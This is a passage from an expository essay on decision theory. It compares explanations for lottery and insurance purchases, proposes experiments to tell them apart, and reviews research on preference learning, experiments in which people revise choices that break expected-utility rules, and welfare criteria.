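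| What the AI might believe about the 60 percent | Success rate of A overall | Success rate of B overall | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works for none of them and B for two thirds | 20% | 80% | B |
| A works for all of them and B for none | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can work out only a range. In the AI's view, B's success rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

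Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action. This tends to be easier when the new conditions were common in training. If 90 percent of the patients in training had naturally had healthy blood pressure, and the treatments had worked just as well for them, the AI would have to believe that B works for at least 90 percent of the new patients and A for at most 55 percent. The observer could then be sure the AI would choose B.

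## What further evidence would tell the explanations apart?

A researcher or a lottery operator can change the ticket, the draw or the buyer's circumstances instead of waiting for them to change. They can choose changes for which the four explanations predict different responses.

### Five changes to the example

The person in the example has $50,000 and buys a $2 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000,000. To get predictions in dollars, we have to give each explanation a definite form:

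- Convex utility: the person has the three-line curve.
- Probability weighting: they value money in proportion and distort chances as mildly as racetrack bettors seem to, with an α of 0.928 in Prelec's formula.
- Enjoyment: they have logarithmic utility and get $2 worth of fun from each ticket.
- False belief: they have logarithmic utility and think the chance of winning is 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the true figure.

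The table shows the most each of these people would pay for a ticket. The seller shows them a picture of a million dots, one of them red, to make the odds vivid. In the last row, each of the two prizes has its own one-in-a-million chance, so the average payout is still $1.

| Change | Convex utility | Probability weighting | Enjoyment | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.09 | $10.80 | $2.15 | $3.04 |
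| A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 instead | $1.00 | $2.45 | $2.99 | $0.99 or $19.80 |
| $20,000 more wealth | $1.00 | $10.80 | $2.19 | $3.82 |
| A vivid picture of the true odds | $2.09 | $10.80 | $2.15 | $0.15 |
| An immediate, private draw | $2.09 | $10.80 | $0.15 to $2.15 | $3.04 |
| Two prizes of $500,000 | $2.08 | $9.21 | $2.24 | $4.80 |

At a price of $2, extra wealth stops the person with convex utility from buying, the picture stops the person with the false belief, and the private draw may stop the person who plays for fun. Someone who still buys after these three changes probably overweights small chances, if the predictions in the table are right. Most of those predictions depend on further assumptions.

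The ticket with the smaller prize is an imperfect test because only convex utility gives a firm prediction about it. Even that prediction fails if the curve is convex just above the person's customary wealth, as Markowitz thought. Under probability weighting, the ticket is worth $1.30 if α is 0.98 and $14.50 with the 1992 formula. The person who plays for fun may get little of it from a $1,000 prize if they enjoy imagining life as a millionaire. The person with the false belief would pay 99 cents if they read the new odds correctly, and $19.80 if they overestimate every chance of winning twentyfold.

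Extra wealth separates the explanations better if we track insurance purchases as well as ticket purchases. With $70,000, the person with convex utility drops both, and the person who overweights small chances keeps both. The other two keep the ticket but drop the policy, because it costs $110 and they would pay only about $108. That $2 difference would be hard to detect in practice. Also, if the utility curve moves as people get used to being richer, the person with convex utility will start buying again.

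The picture of the dots works only if it changes what the buyer believes about the odds, so the seller should ask the buyer what the odds are before and after showing it. If people overweight one in a million because they cannot grasp the number, the picture could reduce the weight they give it. It may also affect the other buyers, by spoiling a daydream.

The private draw removes suspense, company and time to daydream, but not the thrill of winning, so a person who plays for that thrill would keep buying.

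Splitting the prize affects the price differently under each explanation. The two people with logarithmic utility prefer the split because two smaller prizes are worth more to them than one large one. Under rank-dependent weighting, the price falls by about 15 percent because a 2-in-a-million chance has less than twice the weight of a 1-in-a-million chance. If people weight each prize separately, as in the 1979 version of prospect theory, the price stays at $10.80. The person with the false belief would pay only $2.40 if they think their chance of winning anything is still 1 in 50,000.

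One buyer can also have several reasons. Suppose a person gets $1 worth of fun from a ticket, overestimates the chance of winning tenfold, and would therefore pay up to $2.52. Correcting the belief with the picture lowers this to $1.15, and removing all the fun with a private draw lowers it to $1.52. Either change alone stops the person from buying at $2, so a researcher who tried only the picture would attribute the purchase to the false belief, and one who tried only the private draw would attribute it to the fun. Researchers could detect both reasons by also combining the changes and recording the highest price people would pay.

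### Choosing the most informative question

Designers of robo-advisers, which are programs that recommend investments, also have to choose between hypotheses about a client's attitude to risk. They can ask only a limited number of questions before the client gives up. One method scores each possible question by its distinguishing power. For two hypotheses, i and j, this is

(what a person of type i would lose by choosing as j would) × (what a person of type j would lose by choosing as i would).

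The score is zero if both types would give the same answer, and high only when each type would clearly reject the other's choice.

For example, the person with convex utility values the 1-in-1,000 ticket at $1.00, and the person who plays for fun values it at $2.99. At a price of $2, the first would lose about $1.00 by buying and the second about $0.99 by not buying, so the distinguishing power is 1.00 × 0.99, or about 0.99. At $1.10, it is only 0.10 × 1.89, or about 0.19, because the person with convex utility would lose only about $0.10 by buying. The original ticket has no distinguishing power at $2, since both people buy it.

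After each answer, the program lowers the probability of every hypothesis about the client's attitude to risk that would make that answer a poor choice. It then looks for the question that best separates the remaining likely hypotheses. In simulations, fewer than 50 questions chosen this way gave a satisfactory estimate of a client's attitude to risk. In one set of simulations with 36 possible attitudes, randomly drawn questions took up to 5,000 rounds.

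The simulated clients always chose what was best for them, and the program's list usually included their true attitude. When it did not, the program tended to attribute the closest available attitude to the client. Even well-designed questions cannot separate explanations that predict the same choices. No gamble can distinguish rank-dependent weighting from the kind of loss aversion that mimics it, so a researcher needs another kind of evidence.

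An adviser may not need to know the client's exact attitude. In *PreFER* (2026), a robo-adviser learns from clients' scores for its recommendations and stops once a recommendation scores above the client's threshold. This is enough to choose a portfolio the client can judge, but two explanations that lead to the same portfolio today may imply different ones if the client's wealth changes.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

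Some decisions reveal more than others about what people value, even when nobody designs them. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The doctor does best to treat a patient whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least c.

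An observer can learn how doctors compare the two mistakes only when the tests leave some doubt. If the tests were perfect, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who needed treatment, whatever the doctor's value of c. When the tests are uncertain, doctors with different values of c treat different patients. A doctor who treats at a 12 percent chance but not at 8 percent has a c in between, and so considers a missed heart attack roughly 7 to 12 times as bad as needless treatment.

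Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to

1 / (p_c × ε),

where ε is the acceptable error in c, and p_c measures how common patients are whose chance of a heart attack is close to c. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many decisions. If no patient is ever a borderline case, no number of decisions is enough.

Their result extends to some doctors who make mistakes. For instance, a doctor might ignore one of the test results and do the best they can with the others. If the observer knows what the doctor ignores, the observer can still infer c from the doctor's decisions. Under further conditions, the observer can infer c even with only a list of things the doctor might be ignoring.

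Insurance and lottery purchases reveal attitudes to risk for the same reason. But Laidlaw and Russell generally assume that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a doctor who treats a patient whose chance of a heart attack is really 10 percent may dread missing a heart attack or may overestimate the chance. Observing more borderline decisions would not show which.

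### Asking people about their beliefs and reasons

Barseghyan and colleagues suggest combining surveys of how people perceive risks with records of what they choose, so that researchers can assume less about either. Suppose a household with a 5 percent chance of a claim chooses its deductible as if the chance were 11 percent. If it reports an 11 percent chance in a survey, it probably misjudges the risk. If it reports 5 percent, probability weighting or dread is the more likely explanation.

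This assumes that the household acts on the number it reports. Someone who chose a policy on a vague feeling, without ever thinking about the chance of a claim, may make up a figure when asked. Researchers also have to ask about the belief that affects the choice. Lottery players who underestimate the average payout, as in the American survey, may still overestimate the chance of a jackpot.

Response times are easy to record, even without people's cooperation. Researchers often find that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so a buyer who hesitates at $2 but not at $1 probably values the ticket at close to $2. Response times could therefore replace the assumption that people make more mistakes when options are close in value. They would not explain why the ticket is worth $2 to the buyer, since people who overweight the chance of winning and people who enjoy playing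 should both hesitate near the most they would pay.

A quick answer can also mean that a person has barely thought. In an online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) let people revise choices that broke a rule they had said they wanted to follow. Those who changed their choices to fit the rule made their first click after 28 seconds, while those who gave up the rule took 41 seconds. The people who kept the rule may have been surer that it was right. But people who left the conflict unresolved took only 27 seconds, and a strong preference is unlikely to explain their speed.

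Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched all of them. Comments like this can help distinguish a slip from a considered exception, but only if people know why they chose as they did and don't invent a respectable reason afterwards. For example, a lottery player who overestimates the odds can sincerely say that they play for fun.

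### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Leonard Savage once reversed a choice that broke the rules of expected utility theory, and wrote, "I have corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether other people would also consider their own such choices errors.

Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first decided whether to let each of six rules determine some of their choices. One rule was independence, the main axiom that probability weighting breaks. It requires that if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you also prefer a 50 percent chance of playing A to a 50 percent chance of playing B, as long as what happens otherwise is the same in both cases. Participants then chose between gambles that often lead people to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and could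 change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Every decision could affect what they earned.

About 85 percent of participants accepted each rule, but accepting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. When they saw that their choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards.

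To check that people were not just agreeing with any rule they were shown, the experiment included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10 percent accepted these. The check is less reassuring for independence. In the online experiment, which had 500 participants and focused on that rule, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite equally often.

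In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases: the rule against circular preferences, and the rule that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the second result. Bayle and colleagues found no such effect for independence. This could mean that people stand by choices that reflect probability weighting, but the researchers suggest that people may simply fail to see how they have broken a complicated rule.

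People who do change their choices may be deferring to the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test whose questions each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36 against 17 percent). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27 against 30 percent). If careful thought showed people that independence was right, we would expect the higher scorers to favor it more.

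Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought the original design made the rules look too attractive. They left out the nonsensical opposites, which might make any sensible rule seem appealing, and let all 237 participants revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also set out the gambles in a way that made it easier to see why someone might break a rule. One pair looked like this:

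| Chance | Gamble 1 pays | Gamble 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 percent chance of €30. The first is better because it also offers a 42 percent chance of €9, compared with 38 percent for the second. But anyone who picks the first has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to pick the second.

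With these changes, support for the rules ranged from 40 to 83 percent. About a quarter of the cases were violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify. In 70 percent of those, participants rejected the rule and kept breaking it, while in 30 percent they accepted the rule and corrected their choices. The experiment included a rule related to independence but did not test independence in general. Together, the two experiments suggest that the proportion of mistakes depends heavily on which rules people see and whether researchers present reasons for breaking them.

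In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke independence down into six simpler rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of these choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. About half of the pairs did not conflict, which let them measure how often people change an answer just because someone asks. Of the 237 students who completed a second session a few weeks later, most changed their minds only when their choices conflicted.

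| Measure, among students who completed both sessions | Result |
|---|---|
| Revised choices that conflicted | 46.0% |
| Revised choices that did not conflict | 1.9% |
| Inconsistent choices, at first and at the end | 22.4%, then 8.4% |
| Circular choices, at first and at the end | 38.1%, then 5.3% |

The one exception was a rule that tells people to ignore what might have happened but did not. Students did not become more consistent with it. Regret involves comparing what happened with what might have happened, so this fits Herweg and colleagues' results. Benjamin and colleagues also found that random variation in the students' choices fell by about 70 percent, with no clear change in their average dislike of risk.

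All of these experiments assume that people's revised choices are closer to what they want. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by appealing to the choices a person would make after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. They acknowledge that moving towards those conditions might not always bring a person's choices closer to the ideal ones. Participants may also revise their choices to match what they guess the researchers hope to see, although letting them keep their original choices reduces that pressure.

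Revision experiments would help with only part of the insurance and lottery puzzle. Benjamin and colleagues used only probabilities of 25 and 50 percent, so their results do not show whether people would revise the weight they give to a one-in-a-million chance. Also, a person with a convex utility curve or a false belief about the odds can still satisfy every rule of expected utility theory, and so would have no inconsistency to correct.

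### What should count as good for the buyer?

Even if further tests established exactly why a person buys a lottery ticket, an adviser would still have to decide which of the person's reasons to respect.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge what is better for people directly from their choices. Roughly, an option x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The person with the false belief would pay up to $3.04 for the ticket before seeing the picture of the dots and up to 15 cents afterwards. By this criterion, buying the ticket is better than not buying it at 10 cents, and worse at $4. At $2 the criterion gives no answer, because the person's choice depends on whether they have seen the picture.

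This approach never overrules a person who always chooses the same way, which is both its advantage and its weakness. If nobody ever shows the person the picture, they will always buy the ticket at $2, and the criterion will count the purchase as good for them. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, and an obvious one is to disregard choices people make when they misunderstand their options. The ticket would then be worth 15 cents. But an observer needs evidence of the misunderstanding, and purchases alone may not provide it.

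In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use choices to identify mistakes as well as preferences. They consider a person who, after a coin lands heads several times, chooses a bet that pays $9 if the next toss is tails over one that pays $10 if it is heads. If the person values money equally however the coin lands, they must think tails is more likely, whatever the shape of their utility curve. The gambler's fallacy is a far more natural explanation than a taste for betting on a change, and it also accounts for other things people do.

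The argument assumes that how the coin lands does not affect the value of money. Hardly anyone would dispute that for a coin, but the same kind of assumption failed for Mr. Smith, who would value money less if his wife died. Bernheim objects in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that accounts of people's hidden aims can rest on assumptions nobody can verify. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) reply in effect that economists who treat every choice as rational need such assumptions too, and that similar ones can reveal people's mistakes.

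Neither approach settles how to treat a decision weight. Suppose a person knows the odds, gets no fun from playing, and would pay up to $10.80 for the ticket however anyone describes it. Kőszegi and Rabin's coin test would reveal no false belief to correct. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the ticket would be worth $10.80 to the person. An adviser who regards the weight as a distortion would value it at $1, and nothing the person does could prove the adviser wrong. Barseghyan and colleagues argue that knowing what drives a choice at least makes the disagreement clearer. If a false belief drives the choice, for example, people can debate whether to judge the person's welfare by that belief or by the true odds.

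A thrill is easier to accept as part of a person's good, unless it depends on a mistake. Suppose a person enjoys a week of daydreaming only because they wrongly think their ticket has a 1-in-50,000 chance of winning. Their enjoyment is real, but seeing the picture of the dots would end it, and they would then refuse to pay $2 for a ticket. That refusal does not show whether they were worse off during the weeks when they bought tickets and enjoyed them.
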